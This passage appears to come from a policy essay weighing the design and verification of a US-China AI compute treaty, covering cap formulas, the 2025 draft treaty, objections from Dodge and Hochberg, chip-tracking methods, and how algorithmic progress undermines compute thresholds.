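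It would be better to exchange small steps that each side can check. Washington might give China a register of large American data centres and license it to rent a fixed amount of computing power for six months. In return, China would provide a register of its own. Washington could offer more once inspectors had confirmed a cap. Rented computing suits this because Washington could cut off access. The Iran nuclear deal also tied sanctions relief to confirmed steps, but Iran had to act first, and China would probably insist that both sides act at the same time.

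### Equal caps, ratios and freezes

Even if both governments wanted a cap, they would disagree about its form. Suppose again that State A has 100 units of compute and State B has 20.

| Rule | A may have | B may have | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze at present levels | 100 | 20 | A stays five times ahead |
| Equal cap at 100 | 100 | 100 | B can catch up |
| Equal cap at 20 | 20 | 20 | A must give up 80 units |
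| Fixed ratio of five to one, with A doubling | 200 | 40 | A's lead grows from 80 units to 160 |
| Each may add 50 | 150 | 70 | A's advantage falls to about two to one |

The state that is ahead will prefer a freeze or a fixed ratio, and the state that is behind will prefer an equal cap. Each can call its choice fair, because a freeze requires both to stop on the same day and an equal cap gives both the same rights. A fixed ratio without a ceiling does not stop either state from building, though it may sound like a compromise.

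Navies faced this problem in 1922, when the Washington Naval Treaty set the battleship tonnage of the United States, Britain and Japan in the ratio 5:5:3. Japan accepted the smaller share partly because the other two also agreed not to build new fortified bases in much of the western Pacific. Later Japanese governments wanted equality, and the treaty ended in 1936.

Easing chip export controls could play that part in an AI treaty. China might accept a lower ceiling if the United States sold it enough chips to reach that ceiling quickly, or the United States might accept an equal ceiling if China let inspectors in first. A ceiling would also give the easing a defined end point.

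How a treaty affects each country also depends on what it limits. The 2025 draft treaty limits the size of each new training run. Both countries can already train models larger than it allows, so on paper the limit is equal from the first day. But the draft does not cap the number of chips a country may use to run models, and the United States has about three times as many AI chips. American companies could also keep their existing large models, while Chinese companies could not legally train new ones of the same size. The draft might therefore preserve part of the American technological lead for the first few years, although Scher and colleagues list the loss of that lead as a drawback of their plan. China would probably ask for something in return.

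### Whether anyone can count and cap AI

Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, reject all of these designs in principle. The article appeared in the journal of the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank long sceptical of arms control. This part of the argument is in the middle section, which they disclose was largely written by the AI model Claude from ideas that came up in a conversation with one of them.

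They argue that arms control works by counting weapons, whereas AI is a general industrial capability. The same model can write a legal brief and help with a phishing campaign, and an inspector would see no change in the equipment. They think inspectors cannot verify, and treaties cannot cap, the chip time, model weights, engineers and electricity that countries compete over.

Dodge and Hochberg also expect any limit to favour China. American courts would hold American companies to a treaty, while the Communist Party would make sure Chinese companies could ignore it. China is behind in the best models and in the hardware to run them, so it would gain by slowing everyone else down while it sped up. They want the United States to move as fast as possible and deny China chips, machinery, software and cloud access.

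The example of the legal brief is a strong objection to a treaty on how people use AI, but a weaker one to a limit on training. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a review of the engineering evidence, explains that governments focus on computing power because large training runs need buildings and a great deal of electricity, exporters can refuse to sell the chips, and engineers can count operations. Fewer than 20 factories make the advanced chips, according to Scher and Thiergart, and Belfield thinks a basic register could start with reports from six companies.

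Dodge and Hochberg's own policy depends on these facts. If American officials can follow chips well enough to keep them out of China, they can also count a large share of them. But verifying a cap on training demands more than denying chips, because a government must know what owners do with their chips as well as where the chips go.

That second task is much harder. Ansari reports that software has identified AI training with 95% accuracy from signs such as power use and network traffic, but only where operators were not trying to hide it. A group of 5,000 H100s draws about 6 megawatts, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes. Scher and Thiergart think a determined state could hide several such groups and link them for a single training run. At full rated speed, one group could exceed the draft treaty's limit in a little over two days.

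They therefore recommend tracking chips from the factory instead of searching for secret buildings. This would miss the chips that companies have already bought, which Scher and colleagues would look for with sales records, electricity data, intelligence, surprise inspections and rewards for whistleblowers. These methods would probably find most large data centres, but are much less certain to find a few thousand chips on a military base.

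Ansari assessed 20 technical methods and found that the ones a treaty needs most are the least developed. These include meters inside chips and cryptographic proof of how a developer trained a model. Leading companies might need 18 months to four years to develop such meters, and another four years to get them into enough chips. Until then, a treaty would need inspectors inside data centres. Ansari thinks hardware that reveals tampering would be enough, as seals are in nuclear inspections, so the chips don't have to be impossible to break into.

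Dodge and Hochberg are right that an equal cap set above China's present level would benefit China, because it would hold the United States still while China caught up. But their argument does not apply to all limits, since a freeze would keep China behind. Their point about cheating is more serious, because a small hidden programme gives a large advantage when the ceiling is low, as in the 2025 draft. An American president would have to rely on inspectors and intelligence to find such a programme, because no Chinese court would expose it.

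Their alternative has a similar weakness. They describe Chinese buyers obtaining restricted chips with false paperwork in Singapore and renting others through American cloud companies. They cite estimates that the controls, even if well enforced, would remain effective for five to ten years. The controls could keep the United States ahead during that time, but both countries would still be racing afterward.

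### What a limit on computing power would miss

Better algorithms are the largest gap in a limit based on computing operations. If the number of operations needed for a given ability keeps falling to a third of the previous year's level, a run of 10<sup>22</sup> operations would match today's run of 10<sup>24</sup> after a little over four years. Developers could then build, without permission, systems as capable as those the treaty originally banned. To keep the same limit on ability, governments would have to lower the threshold every year, and they would eventually be trying to monitor ordinary home computers.

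Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind modern language models, cut the computing power needed by a factor of about seven, equal to roughly two years of normal progress. Another jump of that size could make a treaty's thresholds obsolete before inspectors knew about it. A new approach that did not need many chips would be an even bigger problem for the treaty.

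The draft treaty therefore also bans research that would lead towards superintelligence or make verification harder. Above 10<sup>22</sup> operations, developers could use only methods on an approved list. Scher and colleagues say that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they see no way to make the treaty last without it. They think thousands or tens of thousands of people could do the banned work, few enough for governments to check through interviews, intelligence and whistleblowers. This is probably the least convincing part of the plan, because satellites cannot detect research and a government that wanted to cheat could hide a small team from inspectors.

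A cap on training also would not limit what people do with finished models. Users can get better results without changing a model's weights, by writing better instructions or letting the model work longer on a problem. A company with more chips can run more copies. Scher and colleagues accept that if someone trains a model that can do much of AI research by itself, governments will have to control how people run models as well as how they train them.

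Such models could also help a government evade inspection. Scher and Thiergart note that security experts now plan for attacks by as many as 1,000 skilled people working for years. With AI that matched human experts, a state might assign the equivalent of 100,000. Chips designed to resist the smaller attack might stay in use for years. The same AI could help inspectors look for weaknesses, but only if both governments trusted it.
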